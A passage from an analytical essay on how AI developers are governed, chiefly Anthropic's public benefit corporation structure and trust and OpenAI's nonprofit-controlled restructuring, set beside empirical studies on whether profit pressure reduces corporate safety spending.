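MPower Financing, a PBC that finances international students, ran short of cash in early 2025, according to Reed Smith's *Decision of First Impression*. Two of its lenders offered $20 million if the company would convert its debt to them into stock, which would raise their combined holding from around 25% to nearly 85%, according to *Delaware Chancery* (2026). A special committee of independent directors approved the deal. Other stockholders sued, alleging that the committee had not properly searched the market for a better deal.

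In an ordinary corporation, handing over control in this way could have triggered the *Revlon* duty to get the best price. Vice Chancellor Cook held that directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have no such duty, because making them pursue only the highest price would contradict the statute, which requires them to balance competing interests. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Court of Chancery Holds “Revlon Duties” Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* (2026) explains that he left open a milder test, which he called "PBC enhanced scrutiny", in which a court would ask whether the directors' balance fell outside the range of reasonableness.

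Cook didn't need to settle that question, because the claims failed under a safe harbour in section 365(b). The safe harbour protects a director's balancing decision if the director was informed and disinterested and the decision was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee members were disinterested. They objected only to the price and never argued that the committee had neglected students or the company's public benefit. Cook dismissed the case with prejudice, so they can't bring the same claims again (Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties* (2026)).

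He suggested that, under a newer safe harbour in section 144, the claims would have failed even if MPower had been an ordinary corporation, so the case was fairly easy. It was also about money, as one would expect when the statute lets only stockholders sue. No Delaware court has yet heard a stockholder argue that a PBC's board gave too little weight to the public in a sale. A court that did might use Cook's milder test.

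### A delay and a release under the same safe harbour

The board in the earlier example delayed a model for 90 days at a cost of $300 million and recorded in its minutes that it expected the company to gain nothing. In an ordinary corporation, those minutes would put the directors at serious legal risk. In a PBC with Anthropic's charter, they would describe the kind of balancing that the statute requires, and the board would not need to add a sentence about the company's reputation. If the directors had read the testers' report and had no conflict of interest, a stockholder would have to show that no sensible person could have approved the delay.

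If the same board read the same report but decided that $300 million mattered more than an uncertain danger, and released the model at once, a stockholder who thought this betrayed the mission would face the same safe harbour. She also couldn't easily claim that the directors were biased by their own shares, because under section 365(c) owning stock, even billions of dollars' worth, does not by itself create a conflict of interest over the balancing.

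Wachtell Lipton summarised the ruling by writing that PBC directors "can and must" balance the three interests. The permission helps a careful board considerably, but the obligation is very hard to enforce. A board that briefly considered the public and then chose profit would almost certainly win in court, though one that never considered the public would be uninformed and might lose.

Defenders of the public benefit corporation (PBC) point to takeovers, where directors of ordinary companies have the least freedom. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter's sale to Elon Musk in 2022. He says that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, their fiduciary duties left them no choice but to sell, because his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation.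 Directors of a PBC could have weighed the effect on the public. The board of an AI developer organized as a PBC could likewise turn down a high offer from a buyer that planned to dissolve its safety teams.

PBCs have little track record at the scale of Anthropic or OpenAI. Ortutay lists the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems among the few listed PBCs, and all are far smaller. Companies can also adopt or drop the status after going public. Veeva adopted it in 2021, eight years after its listing, and since 2020 a Delaware company has needed only a bare majority of the votes to switch in either direction, unless its charter requires more. Stockholders who no longer want the status can therefore turn a PBC into an ordinary corporation, so it matters who holds the votes.

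### Anthropic's five kinds of stock

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* accepts much of this criticism. It says the PBC form lets directors balance interests but makes them answerable only to stockholders. The company created the trust to make directors accountable to others as well. Its five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and hold a special share that lets them elect directors.

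The stock market listing added more share classes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five, and the public can buy one of them.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
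| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects the Class T directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

New Class A shares can't dilute the founders' 50.1% of the vote. The prospectus states that buyers of Class A shares will generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote. If most of the founders can't agree, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes, which would give the public real influence. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

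The founders have a large financial interest in Anthropic as well as votes. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven owns about 240 million Class A shares, and Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for the public benefit. These figures imply that the founders together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, each founder's shares are worth about $21 billion. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that, which would still leave about $4 billion. The pledge may weaken their interest in a higher share price without removing it, since founders who care about the causes they plan to support have a reason to want them well funded.

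### Three seats and a shared one

The trust elects three of Anthropic's seven directors by itself, although the cover of the company's prospectus states that the trust elects a majority of the board. Stockholders elect another three, and the founders decide those elections with their 50.1%. The trust also nominates the seventh, but Ortutay reports that nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

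Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on such a committee. According to KSL, Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of its board, and the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee. That position lets her help to limit the trust's power over the board.

If the trust and the founders disagreed about a dangerous release, each could count on choosing three of the seven directors. The deciding vote would belong to the seventh, whom both sides had accepted. Neither side would have a majority unless the seventh director shared its view, and an investor who wanted to install a more aggressive board would need to win over both the trust and the founders.

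Before the listing, the trust had the right to fill four board seats on its own. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, notes that its appointees became a majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. One of the four appointees, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the arrangements as of October 7, when the trust had still not replaced him. His departure left three directors on each side, and the charter let the chief executive break a tie. The trust had waited years for the right to fill all four seats, but it left this one empty while Anthropic prepared its listing.

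Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company and need no outside approval, as Anthropic (2026) explained when it announced an appointment in January. In late October the trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat was empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. The list supports his view, though people who have run large institutions may be better than machine learning specialists at standing up to a chief executive.

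### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to withstand stockholders, but a large enough supermajority of them has always been able to amend its terms without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described this power as a "failsafe" against the trustees and said that the required supermajority would grow over time as the technology became more powerful.

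Critics saw the failsafe as a loophole. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked, and that too little of the trust agreement was public for anyone to check. An older version of the company's charter gave the trust some protection. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, it required 75% of the board, as well as the stockholders, to approve any charter amendment that affected the trust, so two directors on a board of seven could have blocked one. But the rule covered only the charter, and stockholders might have been able to change the trust agreement instead.

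Anthropic published the agreement with its prospectus in October 2026. The listing changed who could assemble a supermajority, since the founders' company now has more votes than everyone else combined. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported a month earlier that the employees' special class would break ties on some corporate issues.

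If Mowshowitz is right, outside investors can't remove the trust by themselves, which answers the oldest criticism of it. That power has moved to insiders, most of whom joined Anthropic because of its mission. But their savings also depend most on its share price, which makes them the most likely source of amoral drift. If the trustees blocked a release worth tens of billions of dollars, they might have to persuade several thousand employees that the loss to them was justified. The design leaves that judgment to the employees, who might well agree.

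Once enough founders leave and the Class F share disappears, the trust becomes much stronger. KSL reports that the board will then divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, so a hostile investor could not replace all the other directors in one year. Even if someone outside the trust obtained its Class T share, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

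### Who can enforce the trust

If the trustees stop doing their job or the company ignores the agreement, the trustees, Anthropic and the founders' company can each sue to enforce it. Outside stockholders can also sue, but according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes continuously for a year and must keep that much until the lawsuit ends. The 10% calculation excludes the founders' Class F share and any shares that trustees own.

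At Anthropic's valuation, such a holding would cost tens of billions of dollars. Anyone who first bought stock at the November 2026 listing could not qualify until November 2027. The rule stops speculators from suing to attack a cautious trust, but it also stops a small investor who thinks the trust is inactive. She could still sue the directors under the PBC statute if she held $2 million of stock, but she would have to overcome the safe harbour.

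Members of the public cannot enforce the statute or the trust. If the trustees, the founders and Anthropic all agreed to neglect the mission, only a very large investor could object in court, and such an investor would rarely challenge a decision that increased profits.

### Who signs off a release at Anthropic

Choosing directors is a slow way to influence a launch. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise, and the charter that loops examined entitles them to advance notice of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. If they object, they can pressure the directors they chose or replace them.

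The decision follows Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Sharma, a team called the Frontier Red Team studies each new model for skills that would help an attacker break into computers. Under the policy's Risk Report process, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior employee, then judge whether the company has assessed the risks adequately and whether its plan for the model is acceptable. A safety and risk committee of the board helps oversee this work. In October its members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

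Anthropic's board and the trust must both explicitly approve a release when the case for it relies heavily on the claim that the model adds relatively little danger to what other developers' models already pose. This claim is a version of the excuse that somebody else will do it anyway, so it makes sense to send it to trustees with no money at stake. But someone has to decide when a report relies "heavily" on the claim, and Sharma asks who makes sure the company gets the approvals before it proceeds.

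Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker (2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*) that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus that sends a disputed release to the board. Directors of any Delaware company can overrule its chief executive, so this board could always step in, but it might not hear of the dispute in time. Sharma suggests that, before a launch is approved, any developer should have its finance chief work out how a 90-day delay would affect computing bills, customers' contracts and staff pay. A board that discovers these effects only when the testers ask for more time will be tempted to refuse the request.

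### What defenders and critics make of Anthropic's design

Frazier finds Anthropic's structure unusually interesting but calls it a gamble on the character of five people. Because the founders helped choose the first trustees, those trustees may understand the mission, or they may be reluctant to challenge the founders.

Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, expressed a similar view to The Verge, as reported in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026). She said the founders and the trust hold the power between them, so everyone else can only decide whether to trust them to weigh society's interests properly. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute doubted that the trust would be a key mechanism after the listing, because it makes no daily decisions. A former employee told The Verge that the trust had no meaningful power.

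Despite this criticism, the structure does have some effect. Anthropic can give up a large sum for safety without worrying about its next stockholders' vote, which an ordinary listed company could not do. It told investors in writing that they would have almost no say, and still raised $81.3 billion in its offering and a further $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). But the structure mostly protects the founders' judgment. Amodei said on the day of the listing that an "obsession with safety" had been part of Anthropic from the start. The founders have the votes to act on that obsession as long as it lasts, but if it fades, the main obstacle to them is three directors and a shared fourth.

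A public company has to answer investors' questions, and Gadinis thinks this openness could restrain Anthropic as strongly as anything in its charter. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when pursuing the public benefit becomes costly. She also worries that people who are convinced their work is good for humanity may never ask how to measure the benefit.

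### OpenAI's route from charity to company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, so it had no stockholders. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary with capped returns, and the nonprofit's board kept control of it. The board had no duty to the investors and used that freedom to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a PBC that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would have received a large block of stock and spent the proceeds on charity. Former employees, other charities and Musk objected. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, also had some authority over the plan, because American states supervise the use of charitable assets. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and it completed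 the conversion to a PBC that October.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new PBC and the right to appoint and remove all its directors. The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' returns. Ellen Aprill, a charity law scholar interviewed by Stokel-Walker, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than the earlier proposal, which would have left the nonprofit mainly making grants.

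### The attorneys general's conditions

Both attorneys general attached conditions before agreeing not to oppose the restructuring. Under the most unusual one, the PBC's directors may consider only the company's mission on questions of safety and security, not the financial interests of stockholders or any other interest. Section 365 would normally have them balance the mission with those other interests. In principle, OpenAI's directors therefore have less freedom than Anthropic's to favor profit in decisions about safety.

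Under this condition, OpenAI's directors should ignore the $300 million when they decide on the 90-day delay and ask only whether waiting serves the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most work at least as well as people) benefits all of humanity. But a director can honestly believe that a faster release also serves humanity, because sick people need better medicine or because a less careful rival would otherwise lead. She could also argue that the company can't pursue its mission without revenue. It would be hard to tell from the minutes whether she believed these arguments or simply preferred profit. The directors may also disagree about whether a decision is a safety matter, since almost any choice about a frontier model affects both safety and sales.

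The conditions also allow the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which is outside the company's management, to require changes, including halting a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. No other American frontier developer has given a body outside its management such an explicit power to impose precautions that neither the law nor the company's framework requires.

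The committee can slow or stop a release that others have approved. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards, and then Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee has to learn of a problem before it can intervene. Delaware's conditions help with this by letting the committee's chairman attend the PBC's board meetings and see the information the PBC's directors see.

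### The same people on both boards

A board that appoints another board is a weak check if the same people sit on both. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the PBC's board, so when the Foundation judges the company's conduct, they are largely judging their own. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that for people in this position it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

Delaware's attorney general required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who do not serve on the PBC's board, including the chairman of the safety committee. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs that committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined him there in September 2026, a month before the deadline, and attends the PBC's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. The two can't outvote the Foundation's other directors,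 but they can question PBC decisions that they had no part in approving.

Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the Foundation also has money at stake. Its holding was worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured. If halting a release cut the company's value by a tenth, the Foundation would lose about $13 billion that it could have spent on medical research and other good causes. Foundation directors who sit on the PBC's board must not consider that loss when they decide safety questions, but because they are also responsible for the charity's wealth, they would almost certainly be aware of it.

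OpenAI's overseers therefore have stronger legal powers than Anthropic's and are less independent. The Foundation can dismiss the whole board and its committee can halt a model's release, whereas Anthropic's trustees can do neither alone. But Anthropic's trustees don't run the company they supervise or profit from its growth. A developer could combine strong powers with independence by letting people with no board seat and no stake in its stock halt releases, but none has done so.

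### Musk v. OpenAI and the question of who may complain

Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and others had taken his gifts for a charity and then built a business for private gain. Musk's motives were open to doubt because he owned a rival, xAI, by then, but his complaint raised the question of who can make a nonprofit return to its purpose if it abandons it.

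The state attorney general is usually the one who can enforce a nonprofit's mission in court. Donors give up most of their say along with their money, unless they can prove that they attached terms to the gift. Much of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI depended on whether old emails and conversations had created such terms. In March 2025 a federal judge in California refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued, and OpenAI went ahead with it seven months later. As of November 2026, the lawsuit had not undone the change, and the OpenAI Foundation still controlled the public benefit corporation.

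The attorneys general had more effect on OpenAI than Musk did. Because they had authority over the charity's assets and could refuse their consent, they were able to obtain the safety conditions. Their continuing role gives OpenAI's mission an enforcer outside the company. Anthropic's mission has no such enforcer because Anthropic was never a charity. Aprill points out that OpenAI has to publish so little about its governance that outsiders find it hard to judge how well it works. Both attorneys general are also elected officials with many other duties, and neither has a staff of AI testers.

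### Founders' votes at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Google's 2004 prospectus for going public also made a promise, prominently featuring the motto "Don't Be Evil", which, as Ortutay notes, had no legal force. Its parent company, Alphabet, has an ordinary charter. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with ten votes each and together cast just over half of all votes. They could support an expensive precaution or insist on a launch even if every other stockholder objected.

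Google DeepMind once sought an arrangement closer to Anthropic's. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for more independence, including a legal structure like a nonprofit's, and that Google had refused. DeepMind's safety framework sends decisions about dangerous models to internal review bodies. The members of these bodies work for the company that wants to sell the models, and no trust or foundation can overrule them.

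Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can choose the directors who would have to restrain him. He can be as cautious as he likes, within the limits that a Delaware court set for Craigslist's founders, but he can also change his mind at any time because the charter gives safety no special status.

People who defend founder control say that it frees a company from impatient investors and makes clear who is responsible. Founder control has not obviously hurt investors. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies that went public after 1980 with several classes of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders with the strongest prospects may be the ones who can demand extra votes, so the votes may not have caused the higher returns.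 The figures also measure only stockholders' returns, so they don't show whether founders with secure control spend more to protect people outside the company.

Musk's xAI registered as a Nevada public benefit corporation in 2023 but had dropped the status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. xAI merged with his social network X in 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026. SpaceX had moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies require shareholders to hold a minimum stake, set as high as 3% of the stock, before they can sue on the company's behalf.

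xAI did not need a regulator's approval to change its corporate form, and it did not announce the change. CNBC found it in Nevada's records and reported it in August 2025, more than a year later.

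## Evidence on profit pressure and safety spending

Shielding a board from stockholders protects the public only if stockholders' demands would otherwise make the company less careful. DuPont's refusal to build an incinerator shows that profit can have this effect, but a single case can't show how often or how strongly it does. AI developers publish too little about their safety spending for a statistical test. The best measurements come from older industries, where American agencies have counted injuries, violations and chemical spills for decades.

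### Earnings forecasts and injuries

Stock analysts forecast the earnings of listed companies, and investors can punish a company that falls short. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) gives the example of eBay, whose share price fell 22% after it missed one forecast by a penny. A manager who expects to miss narrowly can close the gap by cutting training and maintenance or making people work faster.

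*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared injury rates at companies that met or just beat their earnings forecasts with rates at companies that missed or comfortably beat them. Managers who only just reach a forecast may have strained to do so. The study matched government injury records from 2002 to 2011 with company accounts. Its sample contained 35,350 yearly workplace records from 868 companies, according to The Pump Handle, a public health blog. Injury rates were about 12% higher at companies that met or just beat their forecasts, and the extra injuries were associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending.

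The gap was smaller in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in insurance, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. So managers seem to take more care when injuries cost the company more. But companies that only just meet their forecasts may differ from others in ways that don't show up in their accounts. Caskey and Ozel also had to infer cuts in safety spending from broader categories of spending.

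Analysts can also make companies safer. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that companies followed by more analysts had lower injury rates, and their managers were more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. Managers can still cut corners to meet analysts' forecasts, but analysts who ask about accidents make those cuts harder to hide.

### Debt, cash and growth

Companies also cut safety when they run short of money. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied 25,380 American workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies between 2002 and 2009. They could compare the same workplace across years for the 7,918 workplaces that appeared more than once. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets, a typical variation in the sample, its injury rate the following year was higher by 5.6% of the average rate.

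Debt might rise for reasons that also cause accidents, such as bad management. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that suddenly gave some companies more or less cash: a tax holiday in 2004, the financial crisis and large swings in the oil price. The results imply that a typical increase in cash flow lowers injuries by roughly 8% to 12%. Cohn and Wardlaw warn that something they did not observe could explain part of the pattern. An earlier, smaller study also found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt.

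Chemical and oil spills are closer to the AI case because they harm people outside the company. *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills* (Cohn and Deryugina, 2018) uses American spill reports from 1990 to 2012. A typical increase in a company's cash flow was associated with about 2% fewer spills that year and about 3% fewer the next. The tax holiday and the financial crisis again gave results in the same direction, with larger but less precise estimates. Companies with fast-growing sales had more spills. Cohn and Deryugina explain this with a model in which production and prevention compete for scarce capital, so a company with better opportunities to expand spends less on prevention.

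Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, found that jumps in metal prices substantially raised injuries and breaches of safety rules at metal mines, because taking time to be careful then meant giving up more valuable output. They also found that changes that gave mines more cash without making production more valuable lowered injuries.

Frontier developers look more like a mine in a boom than a company that can't pay its debts. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its listing, so it could easily afford more testers. But chips used for testing can't serve customers or train the next model, and each week of delay costs more as revenue grows. Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which could quickly leave it unable to pay its debts if its sales stalled.

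### Whether a stock market listing makes companies less safe

*Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) follows 4,257 American coal mines, some of which passed between private and listed owners. It compares each mine with itself, which holds geology and equipment roughly constant. Under listed ownership, violations that inspectors considered unlikely to cause an accident rose by nearly 57%, and deaths rose about fourfold relative to the sample average. The mines did not take more of the most obvious risks. They also produced 13.2% more coal per hour, which added about $3.2 million a year to the average mine's profit.

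The whole effect came from years when coal prices were falling. Gilje and Wittry think that dispersed stockholders can't tell bad luck from bad management in such years, so managers push for output to protect their jobs. Listed companies' mines also committed more violations after the government moved its inspectors farther away, while privately owned mines did not. But only 68 of the 1,411 owners were ever listed, and deaths are too rare for a precise estimate. Companies also choose which mines to buy, which could bias the results, although safety was not getting worse before the sales.

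*Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (2022) reached the opposite conclusion using injury records from many industries. Listed companies had 7.9 injuries per 100 employees, compared with 8.4 at private companies. A comparison of the same workplaces under both kinds of ownership, using 81,468 yearly records, found that listing lowered the injury rate by about 15% of the private average. Newspapers reported more on safety problems at listed companies, and regulators inspected those companies more often and fined them more heavily. When a local newspaper closed, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones. Claire Liang, one of the researchers, told Georgetown McDonough's *Office Hours* that listed companies are also better funded. The evidence is again limited because companies choose whether to list, and those that do may already be better run.

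Other comparisons are inconclusive. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that injuries fell after private equity firms bought listed companies, by 11% to 15% according to the University of Georgia's *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces*. Private equity firms want profit as much as any stockholder, so a weaker profit motive can hardly explain the improvement. Injuries fell more at companies that were more likely to return to the stock market later, which suggests that the buyers expected a safer company to sell for more. *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms* (Shive, Forster and Scheinkman, 2020) examined greenhouse gas emissions from 2007 to 2016. It found that independent private companies were less likely to pollute than listed ones, but private companies with financial sponsors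 were not.

The coal study and *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* may disagree partly because they measure different dangers. A listed company has reason to prevent injuries because reporters and inspectors notice them. Nobody outside a mine notices a skipped precaution that will probably never matter, and coal mines neglected those precautions most. Dangerous capabilities in an AI model resemble the skipped precaution more than the common injury, which favours the coal result as a guide to AI, although it comes from one industry.

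Anthropic's listing may bring scrutiny with less profit pressure, since it must report to investors who have almost no power to replace its board. Alphabet and Meta are already in a similar position because their founders control them.

Research on benefit corporations adds little evidence on safety spending because it mostly measures financial performance. Arikan and Tosun (2023) compared British companies that held B Corp certification, a private label for social responsibility, with other companies from 2006 to 2019. Profitability fell at private companies with the label and rose at listed and charitable ones, but the study did not measure safety. A label or legal form may also be a poor guide to how a company behaves. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) warns that investor pressure can lead a listed company of this kind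 to abandon its social goals in practice without changing its charter.

### From injured workers to a rare catastrophe

Workers have protections that the victims of an AI catastrophe would lack. Employers must insure them, unions bargain for them, and they can ask for higher pay or leave a dangerous job. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a typical increase in injuries was associated with a 6.1% lower company value, so shareholders already bear part of the cost of injuries. If companies cut spending on worker safety despite these pressures, one would expect them to cut safety spending more readily when the victims are strangers who can't charge them for the harm.

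The size of the effect doesn't apply to AI developers. Workplace injuries are frequent enough to measure, and a company can learn from them. The average workplace in Cohn and Wardlaw's sample had 353 employees and about 15 injuries a year, so a 5.6% increase means less than one more injury a year. Researchers can detect so small a change only because they have tens of thousands of records. If cuts to safety spending raised an AI developer's yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 1.5%, it would probably go decades without one whether or not it made the cuts.

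Some of the mechanisms may not apply to AI either. Tired miners have more accidents, but an AI developer can let its staff rest and then repeat a test or withhold a model. The founders of an AI company may also fear a catastrophe that would kill them too, whereas a mine owner who lives elsewhere is in no danger from a collapsing roof. But the protections that narrowed the gap Caskey and Ozel found are weak in AI. Government contracting even discouraged safeguards in 2026, when the Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping restrictions on its models.

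### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI formed a team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, over four years. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported the same month, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received its 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

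The pledge was also less generous than it sounded because it covered a fixed amount of computing power. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and doubled its capacity every year, it would have 1,600 units after four years, and the promised 20 units would be just over 1% of the total.

Pressure from stockholders cannot fully explain the failure, because a nonprofit board with no duty to investors controlled OpenAI the whole time the team existed. But the team needed the same chips that OpenAI used for its products and new models, and the company still needed investors' money to buy more. Internal politics may have mattered too, since Sutskever had voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 and lost his own board seat when Altman returned.

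### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published a figure with a clearer basis, estimating that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Research driven by AI itself took about 12%. The estimate is Anthropic's own and covers only one week, and a large experiment could easily change the weekly share. It also excludes the computing power used to serve customers, so safety's share of Anthropic's total would be smaller unless much of the rest also went to safety.

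Anthropic adds in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its measurements to shift if developers coordinated to slow down. If so, its current allocation reflects both competition and its own view of how much safety research is worth doing. The company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, which would make later ones more reliable.

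Anthropic's prospectus gives totals for revenue, cash and computing commitments, but not how much goes to safety. The founders' letter describes the revenue lost by holding back a model as "substantial", which is too vague to compare with anything. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to sound as much like a normal company as possible. A company addressing investors has reason to do this, so the prospectus may understate what Anthropic would give up.

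Comparable figures for the other developers are hard to find:

- **OpenAI:** In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience" together. This is charitable spending across two fields, so it does not reveal the company's own safety budget.
- **Google:** Alphabet reports research and development as a single total, which covers far more than AI.
- **Meta:** The $5 billion that its board cited in 2022 was mainly about protecting users of its social networks, for example by removing harmful posts.
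- **xAI:** SpaceX's accounts combine its AI business with other operations, and xAI has given no safety share like Anthropic's.

Staff numbers are also scarce. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the company's staff working on the safety of future, more powerful AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. A company that also counted everyone working on security, misuse or the reliability of its current products would report a much larger number.

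### A third of the research budget

In October 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is less than a fifth of that share. For a developer that spends $10 billion a year on research computing, 6% would be $600 million and a third would be $3.3 billion.

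But the proposal concerned whole budgets, and including salaries may change the comparison. Suppose the same developer also spends $5 billion on research staff, 30% of whom work on safety. Safety would then receive 14% of the developer's spending ($2.1 billion of $15 billion) but only 6% of its computing power. Many safety experiments use small models, so a safety researcher may need fewer chips than a colleague who trains large ones.

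Also, nobody yet knows whether a third is the right share. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed minimum shares of computing power for customers and for transparent safety research. Gan (2026) asks in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* where additional computing power for safety should come from. A company that takes it from customers provides less service now but builds its next models on schedule. Taking it from research on more capable models delays those models, which leaves more time to make them safe but postpones their benefits.

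In Gan's main example, a programme that took computing power from customers and used more of it early cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the starting chance was 25%, it fell to 14%. These figures come from a model whose inputs nobody can measure well, so they are not forecasts, but they suggest that a developer could reduce the risk considerably without slowing its research. However, a company under pressure for revenue would find this option hardest, because it takes service away from paying customers.

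### Why the figures are hard to compare

Much safety work also improves the product. In 2017, safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop a way of training AI on people's judgments of its behaviour. The method later made ChatGPT useful enough to sell. A developer could count such work as safety, product development or both, so the share of its spending it reports as safety could change even if its staff did the same work.

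A rule that set only a minimum share for safety would make this problem worse. A company would fill the quota with safety work that also helped it sell models, since that work costs it least. In Gan's model, fixing a share for safety before anyone knows how well the research will work has little downside, unless the research also makes models more capable. A useful quota would therefore have to define which work counts, and outsiders would have to check compliance.

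Research papers are public, so counting them avoids some of the secrecy. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Papers on safety and reliability made up 18% of those from five companies (383 of 2,157) and 13% of those from six universities (795 of 6,104). Its definition was broad and included work on making a model more reliable after release, while an earlier count it cites covered only technical research on safety before release. Neither count measures spending, since a paper may cost a few thousand dollars or several million, and companies keep some of their research private.

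### Which risks companies study

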